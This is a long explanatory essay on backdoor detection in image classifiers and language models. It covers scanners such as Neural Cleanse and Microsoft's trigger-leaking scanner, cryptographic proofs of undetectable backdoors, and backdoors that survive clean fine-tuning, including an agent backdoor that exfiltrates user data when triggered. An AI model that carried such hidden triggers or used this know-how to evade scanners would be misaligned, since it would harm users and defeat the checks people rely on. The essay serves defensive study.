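There is no reliable count of learned backdoors on hubs, so the main evidence about detectors comes from models that researchers have backdoored themselves. In the tests below, the backdoor is active, meaning the model already shows the planted behaviour whenever the trigger appears in its input. This should make the backdoor easier to detect than a dormant behaviour.

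### Neural Cleanse and image classifiers

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so a scanner can check each class as the attacker's possible target. For each class, Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for a small change that makes the network assign any image to that class. To make a clean traffic-sign network label every sign "speed limit", someone would have to cover a large part of each sign, but if a backdoor makes the network label any sign with a yellow square "speed limit", covering a few pixels is enough.

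The method has four steps:

1. Choose a class, such as "speed limit", and take a set of clean images from all the classes.
2. Search for a small patch that makes the network label nearly all of those images "speed limit".
3. Record the size of the patch, and repeat the search for every other class.
4. Compare the sizes, and flag any class whose patch is unusually small.

The search in step 2 minimises

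classification loss + λ × patch size

The classification loss is low when the network predicts the class under test, and λ sets how much weight the patch's size gets. The optimization resembles ordinary training, except that it adjusts the patch and keeps the network's weights fixed.

To decide which patches are unusually small, Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index for each class:

anomaly index = distance from the median size ÷ (1.4826 × median of all those distances)

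A single extreme value barely moves a median, so one tiny patch has little effect on the value it is compared with. The factor 1.4826 puts the result on the scale of a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The scanner flags a class when its patch is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

Take a network with seven classes and these invented patch sizes:

| Class | Patch size (pixels) | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
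|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 18 | 82 | 5.5 |
| Yield | 88 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Stop | 96 | 4 | 0.3 |
| No entry | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing | 104 | 4 | 0.3 |
| School | 110 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Merge | 120 | 20 | 1.3 |

The median size is 100 pixels and the median distance from that median is 10, so the scanner divides each distance by 14.8. "Speed limit" gets an index of 5.5, so the scanner flags the network.

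If the smallest patch for "speed limit" had been 75 pixels instead of 18, its index would have been 1.7 and the network would have passed. The threshold also produces false alarms. If patch sizes in clean networks were independent and followed a bell curve, about one in five clean networks with ten classes would have at least one class below the cut-off. Real patch sizes may not meet these assumptions, so the false alarm rate has to be measured on clean networks.

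Neural Cleanse also assumes that one patch works on every image. The backdoor that Gu and colleagues described affected stop signs. A patch that also had to change the label of every other sign might need to be much larger, and then it would no longer stand out as unusually small.

### What a broad review found

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested Neural Cleanse and two later detectors, Unicorn and BAN, on ten models they had poisoned. The detectors found BadNets backdoors, the kind in the traffic-sign network, across different types of model. They missed Narcissus, an attack in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. Because the models were all poisoned, the experiment gives little evidence of how often the detectors flag clean ones.

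The same review covers 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, and found that most researchers test their defences under easy conditions. About 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, while only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. The most common test attacks date from 2017. Researchers tested only 58% of the defences against an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it. Most papers also don't report what happens when a user applies the defence to a clean model, so their false alarm rates are unknown.

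Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences. Most of these defences try to remove a backdoor or filter out poisoned data instead of scanning a finished model, so the results are only indirect evidence about scanning. Several defences that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet-1K, where they either left the backdoor in place or ruined the model's ordinary accuracy. One method that sorts training images failed even against the old BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, where the attack success rate stayed at 93.8%. For more than half of the defences, repeating an identical experiment ten times gave noticeably different attack success rates.

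On ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only defence that cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 1% or less while keeping accuracy high, at roughly 66% to 80%. But Metasift examines the training data before training starts, so it cannot help a developer who has only the finished weights.

The reviewers used each defence's default settings and concede that this probably understated how well several of them can perform. A hub scanning thousands of unfamiliar models would face a similar problem, because it could not tune a detector to a backdoor it did not know about.

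### Why language models are harder to scan

Neural Cleanse needs a list of classes to try, which a language model doesn't have. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern models often have more than 32,000 possible tokens. The attacker's target could be a fixed sentence, a brand name or a subtle error in a computer program.

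The trigger is also hard to search for. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. A detector can search for an image trigger by changing a pixel slightly, checking whether that helps, and continuing in the same direction. It can't adjust text this gradually, because tokens are discrete.

Some triggers depend on meaning rather than fixed wording, such as any text implying that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers by searching the model's internal signals. They assumed that the investigator already knew what the backdoor made the model do, which a hub would not know. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

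### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal likely triggers. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. Their scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings, because the outputs often contain poisoned training examples.
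2. It looks for strings of text that recur across the outputs and keeps the largest group of similar ones.
3. It cuts those strings into short sequences, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious sequences.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to indicate a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three signals:

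score = γ × attention + δ × randomness + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer

Attention measures how much the model uses the candidate sequence while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger because backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the surrounding text. Randomness also falls because the trigger narrows the possible outputs, often to one, and the usual answer becomes unlikely. A low total is therefore suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal.

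The candidate triggers are essential because a backdoored model can look normal until its input contains the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that backdoored BERT, an older type of language model, showed abnormal attention on poisoned inputs but normal attention on clean ones. A scanner that checked only attention on ordinary prompts would therefore have no abnormality to detect.

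The scanner can detect a backdoored model without recovering the attacker's exact phrase, because an approximate trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, although Phi-4-mini, a larger model, was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful responses.

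The main test used 41 models that respond to a trigger with a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner caught 36 of them, or 88%. It also caught five of six models that write insecure code when the trigger is present, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the team had trained 45 of the 47 backdoored ones itself.

These results are good, but all 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and the same response. They differed in the underlying model, the method of fine-tuning and the random starting point. The 88% detection rate therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models. The scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models. A scanner with a true false alarm rate of 21% would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

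The training data also made detection easier. Half of the examples used to plant the fixed-response backdoor contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs from step 1, depending on the model and the backdoor.

A topic-based backdoor leaked far less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model trained to react when a user sounded obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a book title, would not have set it off. The experiment tested the idea behind step 1 with different sampling settings and did not run the complete scanner. Still, if the poisoned examples don't appear in step 1, the later steps have no trigger to find.

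Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is mostly true of the search for candidates, although they weighted the three signals differently for the two tasks. The final decision in step 4, however, depends on what the scanner measures. For the fixed response, it measured how similar the model's answers to different questions became. For insecure code, it used a program that finds security flaws, and raised an alarm if the candidate at least doubled the rate of flaws. A backdoor that inserted a false medical claim into otherwise varied answers might get past both measures, and the scanner would need a third one for such claims.

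Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences, "rather than a silver bullet". The scanner needs access to a model's weights, which hubs have. Microsoft has not tested it on models that also handle images. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant result but notes that it offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

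### A test that needs only the model's answers

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a much simpler method that needs no access to the weights. The method sends the model an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then sends each answer back as the next message for up to ten steps. Because fine-tuning shapes what a model tends to write, the exchange may drift toward the fine-tuning data and eventually include a trigger. The method uses keywords to check each answer for malicious output.

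One backdoor detection method was tested in 20 conversations with each of six language models, which had 3 to 15 billion parameters and had been fine-tuned to contain backdoors for the test. It found a backdoor in five of the models but found nothing in Gemma-3 in any of the 20 conversations. Sending the same message ten times exposed a backdoor in only one model, Mistral, with a message about lost credentials.

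Only 23 of the 120 conversations with backdoored models reached a backdoor, or 19.2%. Testing many conversations raises the chance of catching a model. If each conversation has a chance π of exposing the backdoor, and the conversations are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is

1 − (1 − π)²⁰

With π = 5%, this comes to about 64%. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that the formula illustrates their results but doesn't test them, because they estimated π from the same conversations.

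The clean version of Llama-3.2 set off two false alarms. In one conversation it mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition, and in the other it invented a science-fiction story about an AI that monitors people. The test therefore wrongly flagged one of the six clean models. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but the researchers worked this out after seeing the results, so the four-step limit needs to be tested on new models.

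The biggest doubt is that backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning set, compared with 1% to 3% in realistic attacks. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the models had begun to write messages as a user would. Since most of the user messages in the training data were triggers, the models often wrote a trigger and then responded to it at the next step. Hasan and Hossain say that the method could work much worse at realistic rates, which they did not test.

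### Detectors on backdoors that others trained

Published detection rates often come from the team that built the detector. Bullwinkel and colleagues provide a rare check by running two other detectors on their own backdoored models.

BAIT searches for the attacker's planted response rather than the trigger that produces it. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of that response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the tokens that follow. According to Hasan and Hossain, BAIT scored an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. BAIT took first place in round 19 of TrojAI, a US government programme that tests backdoor detectors.

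Models that already have a backdoor tend to adopt another more easily, so ICLScan puts examples of a second, harmless backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. Its developers reported an AUC near 1, but the tester has to know in advance what kind of behaviour the attacker planted.

On the fixed-response models from Microsoft, the detection rates were as follows:

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
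|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan's performance dropped the most, even though the testers gave it the exact planted response. BAIT's dropped less, but it still caught fewer models than Microsoft's scanner. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they may include a clean model in each group.

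Microsoft's team chose the backdoors and built the competing scanner, so the comparison may favour its own method. An AUC also isn't directly comparable to a detection rate at one threshold. Even so, the drop for ICLScan is large enough to matter. A detector can be nearly perfect on its developers' own models and still miss most backdoors of a simple kind in models that another team trained. Microsoft's scanner has not yet had a comparable test on a large set of backdoors that outsiders designed.

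Other detectors monitor a model while it runs to identify when a trigger takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal signals have done this with an AUC above 0.99 in controlled experiments, but may not transfer to a different family of models. Another method, Chain-of-Scrutiny, checks whether a model's reasoning supports its answer. Hasan and Hossain cite a false alarm rate of up to 60% for it on mathematics problems. Both methods can detect a backdoor only when an input triggers it, so they cannot show that a model on a hub is safe before it is used.

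### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model which has passed a scan still has a backdoor:

P(backdoor | pass) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the share of models with a backdoor, d is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and f is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The earlier illustration assumed that 1 upload in 100 had a backdoor, and that the scanner caught 90% of backdoored uploads and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. Suppose instead that 1 upload in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner's rates stay the same. Among a million uploads, 100 of the 1,000 backdoored ones and 949,050 of the 999,000 clean ones would pass. The chance that an upload that passes has a backdoor is then 100 ÷ 949,150, or about 1 in 9,500.

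That calculation assumes that every backdoor is active. If half of the planted behaviours are dormant, and the detector flags those models no more often than clean ones, then 50 of the 500 models with an active backdoor pass, along with 475 of the 500 with a dormant one.

| Planted behaviours | Affected models that pass, out of 1,000 | Chance that a passed model is affected | Chance that a flagged model is affected |
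|---|---|---|---|
| All active | 100 | about 1 in 9,500 | 1.8% |
| Half dormant | 525 | about 1 in 1,800 | 0.9% |
| All dormant | 950 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

If all the planted behaviours are dormant, the scan gives the developer no information about them, and the chance stays at 1 in 1,000. Experiments can show whether real detectors do this badly on dormant behaviours.

The last column shows why a hub could not simply delete every flagged model. Even with only active backdoors, the detector flags 900 backdoored models and 49,950 clean ones, so more than 98% of its alarms are false. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would greatly reduce the number of false alarms, but they would still make up slightly more than half of all alarms.

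Tests with equal numbers of backdoored and clean models can make a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be where backdoors are rare. Hasan and Hossain report that 92% of their alarms were correct in such a test. Their method flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. If those rates held on a hub where 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 1 in 200 flagged models would have one. Six models of each kind are far too few to estimate the rates precisely, but any false alarm rate near that level would produce far more false alarms than correct ones on such a hub.

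Bayes' rule also has a form that separates the evidence from the starting rate:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of backdoored models that pass ÷ share of clean models that pass)

In the example where all backdoors are active, the term in brackets is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, so a pass divides the odds of a backdoor by about 9.5, however common backdoors were beforehand. If half the backdoors are dormant, a pass divides the odds by only 1.8.

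The same thing happens with kinds of active backdoor that the detector cannot recognise. Suppose Microsoft's scanner catches 88% of fixed-response backdoors and never flags a clean model, but only a tenth of the backdoors on a hub are fixed-response and it misses all the others. A pass would then divide the odds that a model has a backdoor by about 1.1.

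## What theory says about certifying a model

Even a scanner that never made a mistake would certify only the released model. The model that a developer deploys depends on more than that:

derived weights = T(released weights, developer's data, training procedure)

A scan can show that the released weights have some property, such as giving the right answer when a trigger is present. Weights derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation or quantization are certain to have that property only if the process preserves it, and the scan examined neither the process nor the developer's data.

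Suppose a sign classifier scores each class and outputs the one with the highest score. The table shows its scores for a stop sign with a yellow square. The attacker's class is "speed limit".

| Model | Score for "stop" | Score for "speed limit" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2.0 | 1.8 | stop |
| After fine-tuning | 1.8 | 2.0 | speed limit |

The released model answers correctly, so even a scan that tested this exact image would rightly pass it. Fine-tuning then moves each score by only 0.2, in opposite directions, and the answer flips. A model that started with −1.0 for "speed limit" would still answer correctly after the same shifts. A scan that checks only the final answers cannot tell these two models apart. A scan that checks the scores might detect the narrow gap, but only if it tries the trigger. Clean models also have narrow gaps on difficult images.

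### What would close the gap

A pass would carry over if two things were known. Every set of weights within some distance of the released ones would have to give the right answer, and the developer's training would have to stay within that distance. If L is the most that any score can change per unit of distance, the answer cannot flip as long as

2 × L × distance moved < gap between the top two scores

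The factor of 2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. With a gap of 0.2 and an L of 5, the guarantee holds as long as the weights move by less than 0.02. If they move by 0.02 or more, the model may still answer correctly, but this is no longer guaranteed.

This is hard to establish for a real network. The condition has to hold on triggered inputs that the tester doesn't know, and L can be very large in a deep network because later layers can amplify a small change in an early one. Quantization fits the scheme best, since rounding to the nearest permitted value moves each weight by at most half the spacing between values. Distillation doesn't fit it, because the student has its own weights and often a different number of them.

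For some properties, ordinary fine-tuning can move a model outside the region that a correct certificate could cover. After Gloaguen and colleagues trained an untampered 3B Llama model on programming exercises, it complied with nearly ten times as many harmful requests as before. No correct certificate that compliance would stay near its original level could have covered the fine-tuned model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

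The scan's result for the released model can also be wrong, and for some models cryptography limits how good any scanner can be. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

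A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the algorithm's running time stays practical as the model grows. Any efficient scanner will therefore flag clean models and models with such a backdoor at almost the same rate, so a pass barely changes the odds that a model has one.

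With query access, the tester can send the model inputs and look at its outputs. The proof for this case applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures. The altered model behaves differently only when part of the input is a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the secret key. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.

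If a random input had a 2⁻¹²⁸ probability of setting off the backdoor, a tester who tried a billion random inputs per second would need about 10²² years on average to find one that did.

This result limits what scanners can detect if they only run the model. A hub also has the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who inspects the network may be able to tell that it contains a signature check.

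With full access, the tester sees the architecture, all the weights and the training data. The proofs for this case cover much simpler models, which have a single hidden layer with fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. In these proofs, the provider uses the right algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

The argument works by reduction. If a scanner could distinguish the tampered random numbers from honest ones, someone could use it to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Even a well-designed scanner would therefore fail unless it could also solve that problem. For one type of network, the problem concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which also underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the other, it is the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden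 group of points that are all connected to each other in a large random graph.

### Backdoors that survive further training

Goldwasser and colleagues also asked whether a developer could destroy a backdoor with some extra training. Gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning, adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the loss. If a small change would not affect the loss, the weight stays the same.

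"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any neural network has a counterpart of similar size that gives the same output on every input. The counterpart has so much redundancy that a small change to any one weight does not affect its output. Gradient descent therefore leaves its weights unchanged, whatever the training data. A developer would notice this extreme case because the model would never learn the new task.

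In a more realistic case, training changes the rest of the network but not the part that checks signatures. That part has no effect on the output for ordinary inputs, so in most natural designs gradient descent should leave it unchanged. The developer's data are clean and training appears to work, but the derived model has the same backdoor as the released one.

Distillation would remove this backdoor if the student learned only from the teacher's outputs. Nobody without the key can find an input on which the backdoored teacher differs from the original, so the developer's training set won't contain one, and the student will receive the same outputs as it would from the original. The dormant behaviours that Chen and colleagues plant must work differently. Their teacher's outputs or internal features on ordinary images must contain some information that a clean teacher's would not.

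The 2022 proofs don't show that one backdoor can have both of the worst properties, surviving gradient descent and being invisible in the weights. The backdoor that survives gradient descent may be visible in the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the invisible ones can survive it.

### Extensions to deeper networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the full-access result to networks with many layers. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could cause a false match in a system that compares pictures. The network's first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays frozen during training, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much.

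An honest network of this type also contains such pairs of inputs, but if lattice problems are hard, nobody can find them efficiently. The provider chooses the random weights so that it knows some of the pairs. The backdoor is therefore mostly the provider's knowledge, and a scan of the weights has almost nothing to detect.

Even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling backdoored models from clean ones. The advantage is the largest possible difference between the share of backdoored models flagged and the share of clean models flagged. If it is 5 percentage points, for example, a scanner that flags 5% of clean models can flag at most 10% of backdoored ones. A pass then divides the odds of a backdoor by at most 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06.

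If a developer takes a model built this way, freezes the first layer and retrains the others on clean data, the two inputs still reach the second layer as almost identical numbers, and well-behaved later layers can't separate them. The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning that changes the first layer.

There is little practical evidence. Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration on 28 × 28 images of clothing, with a first layer that compresses 784 numbers to 256. Their bound on the tester's advantage grows roughly with the square root of 256 ÷ 784, which is 0.57, so it guarantees little at this size, and they leave the exact calculation to future work. In separate tests on single-layer networks, the secret pattern cancelled out about a billion times more closely than any pattern that three search algorithms found. But the statistical proof doesn't cover backdoors that strong, and the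 researchers consider it only plausible that efficient tests would still miss them.

Other papers have tried to cover more ordinary models. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature method to image classification but leaves the full-access case to future research. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) both deal with modern image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the former's backdoors are undetectable by efficient tests, while the latter reports that its backdoors withstood several defences applied after training. Withstanding several defences is weaker evidence than a proof, since another defence might work.

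The broadest result for language models uses obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that any two with the same behaviour look alike. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls this technique impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the models without backdoors in that proof must contain obfuscated circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes another method, which prevents anyone without the key from triggering a language model's backdoor, even if they have full access to the weights. This method doesn't fully hide the backdoor's presence.

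Later work has also weakened one of the original results. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in the lattice-based version from 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the provider's own. The key therefore gives its owner no advantage, although the backdoor is still hidden.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, reach a negative result without using cryptography. In their setup, a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces part of the training data. The detector receives the trained weights and some clean examples, and must decide whether the data was replaced. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

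A proof shows that if there are infinitely many possible training examples, every detector has some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than guessing. This holds even when the detector has the entire training set and knows exactly what clean data look like, so it also holds for a hub's scanner, which has only the weights and a few clean examples.

With a finite number of possible examples, a universal detector needs a training set of at least a certain size. For an error rate of 10%, the minimum is roughly as follows:

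| Dataset | Possible examples | Minimum training set |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10⁶ | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10⁹⁴² |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ | 10¹⁸¹²⁵² |

MNIST has 60,000 training images. The minimum number of examples a detector needs grows with the square root of the number of possible examples, much as in the birthday problem, where a shared birthday becomes likely once a group reaches about the square root of the number of days in a year. With fewer examples, almost nothing repeats, so a detector designed without knowledge of the attack has no pattern to find.

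The theorem's most important condition is that the detector be "universal", meaning that it must work for any clean data and any backdoor, however strange. Real photographs have a great deal of structure that a detector can exploit, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios. They conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker or the data. A pass therefore has no clear meaning until someone states those assumptions. They consider only backdoors planted through training data, and a provider who can edit the weights directly has more options.

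### When defence is possible

Scanning a model before use is harder than checking each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats checking inputs as a game. An attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and must change the function's output on the trigger while changing it on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees a function and one input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

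With unlimited computing time, the defender can win reliably when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels.

The winning strategy is a form of distillation. The defender trains a new function on a random sample of the suspect function's answers, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote of the new functions on the input in question. If the result differs from the suspect function's answer, the input is probably the trigger. The samples must be large enough to learn from but small enough that most of them contain none of the altered inputs.

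Suppose the attacker alters one input in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. Each sample in the proof then contains about 200,000 answers and has less than a one-in-five chance of including an altered input. The defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. But the VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights. For a model with a VC dimension in the billions, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

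The general strategy also takes exponential time. An efficient version exists for classes of functions that are easy to learn. Decision trees have an even faster defence, which checks only how deep in the tree an input ends up. If obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for general circuits. However, Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated example.

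The positive results assume that the trigger is random. Real attackers choose their triggers, which would make the backdoor too easy to hide. The strategy also assumes that it is harmless to learn from the suspect function's ordinary answers, which is false for a teacher built to pass on a dormant behaviour.

### Certified detectors

Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee. *CBD* (2023) certifies that it will detect certain backdoors, based on how a classifier behaves when random noise is added to its inputs. It also bounds the false alarm rate. This bound is essential because a detector that flagged every model would catch every backdoor but be useless.

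A bound on false alarms usually comes from calibration. The tester computes suspicion scores for n examples known to be clean, and sets the threshold so that only a small share α of them would raise an alarm. A new clean example from the same source should then rarely cross it. *RPP* (2026), which looks for poisoned examples rather than backdoored models, proves that

false alarm rate ≤ α + 1 ÷ (n + 1)

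With 99 clean examples and α set to 5%, the limit on the false alarm rate is 6%. Such guarantees are still uncommon. *IDEA* (2026) compares seven detectors that check inputs while a model is running, and lists only its own method as published with a false alarm bound that holds for a limited number of examples. Its experiments use calibration to give the other six the same bound.

The bound does not limit missed backdoors, since a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also holds only if the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples. A hub receives models from many providers who use different data and methods, so a threshold set on one collection of clean models may not suit the next upload.

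Guarantees of detection are even narrower. Pichler and colleagues note that certified defences that add noise cover only very small, very faint triggers. *CBD*'s guarantee also stops applying once a developer fine-tunes the classifier.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing backdoors that nobody can detect to a surgeon washing their hands without first testing for bacteria.

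The basic idea, correcting a program's errors without finding out which inputs cause them, is older than machine learning. For example, suppose an addition program gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 17 and 25, a user can pick a random number, say 40, and have the program compute 17 + 40 and 25 − 40, then add the results, 57 and −15, to get 42. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

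The same trick can remove backdoors from a model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. The proofs cover answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and certain simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. They hold for any model, even one built by a malicious provider, and the method needs only the model's outputs. But nobody knows how to work out the label of one traffic-sign photograph from the labels of other, randomly chosen photographs. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

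Averaging a model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input is easier to apply, and the 2022 paper proves that this neutralises small triggers. But the developer must know in advance how much the trigger changes the input. A provider who knows how much noise the developer will add can use a larger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one.

Another approach is to certify the training process instead of the finished weights. A provider could give a cryptographic proof that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Most providers on a hub choose the data and method themselves, and this approach suits them less well than it suits providers who only supply computing power.

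### How much the worst case matters

Nobody has found an attack like the ones in these theorems on a model hub. The known attackers hid malware in files or rewrote chat templates, which takes no advanced cryptography. The full-access proofs mostly cover networks with random layers that few developers would download, and they don't contradict Microsoft's tests, in which its scanner caught most of the backdoored models. A detector's record is better evidence than an impossibility theorem for estimating the risk from today's attackers.

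A detector's track record can't guarantee that a model has no backdoor. It shows how often the detector catches backdoors that researchers planted by ordinary training, which tends to leave traces. An attacker who can read a published description of the detector has good reason to avoid those traces. The theorems show that better engineering can't always solve this problem, because some backdoored models have no traces that an efficient test could find.

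A model can pass a backdoor scan and still produce an unsafe fine-tuned or distilled model, even without an ideal attacker and sometimes without any attacker. A provider can plant a dormant behaviour without unbreakable cryptography if it can guess well enough how developers will train the model.

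## Experiments on fine-tuned models

### Safeguards lost without an attacker

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when no one intends it to. In a control experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, fine-tuning an untampered 3B Llama model on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4.4% to 42.7%. CodeAlpaca trains the model to answer every request and gives it little practice in refusing. A 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which Gloaguen's team cite, had already found that training on data with no explicitly harmful content can weaken a model's alignment.

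The effect depends heavily on the training data. After training on a set of general instructions, the same 3B model complied with only 11.0% of harmful requests, and the 1B version's rate fell from 13.9% to 10.6%.

The programming exercises also lowered the 3B model's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 56.7% to 34.8%. A developer who measured this would probably change the data or the settings before deploying the model, so 42.7% may overstate what happens in finished products. The 1B model's mathematics training is a more realistic case. The model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 36.7% to 41.4%, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 13.9% to 19.8%. A developer would see a modest improvement in mathematics, and would notice the weaker safeguards only by testing for them.

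Both models are small by current standards. A larger model might lose more or fewer of its safeguards, and the only way to find out is to measure them before and after training.

### Backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning

When Gu and colleagues retrained part of their traffic-sign network on clean images, the backdoor became much weaker. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models*, studied ways to give language models backdoors that resist later fine-tuning. More recent experiments suggest that a provider may not need a special method to make a backdoor last through fine-tuning.

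Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted a backdoor in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools or using websites. When the trigger appeared in a web page or a tool's output, the agent sent the user's private information to an attacker's server. Otherwise, it did its job. The team planted the backdoor in Qwen2.5 models by ordinary training on poisoned examples, then fine-tuned the models further on clean data.

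They measured the results on two benchmarks. τ-Bench tests customer-service agents that call tools, and WebArena tests agents that use websites.

| Benchmark | Clean data for fine-tuning | ASR afterwards | Harmless cases a defence flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | up to 5,000 examples of airline tasks and general tool use | above 90% | 97% |
| WebArena | the original training set without its poisoned examples | 100% | 100% |

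The agents' success at their intended tasks rose at first, so the training was working. The WebArena result is more striking because the developer had ideal data, a cleaned copy of the same dataset that had carried the backdoor. On τ-Bench, the backdoor also survived a change from retail tasks to airline tasks.

The starting models' training data contained the backdoor in half of the examples for τ-Bench and a quarter for WebArena. Such high proportions are plausible here because a malicious provider chooses all of the training data, but they would be unrealistic for an outsider who slips bad pages into a web crawl.

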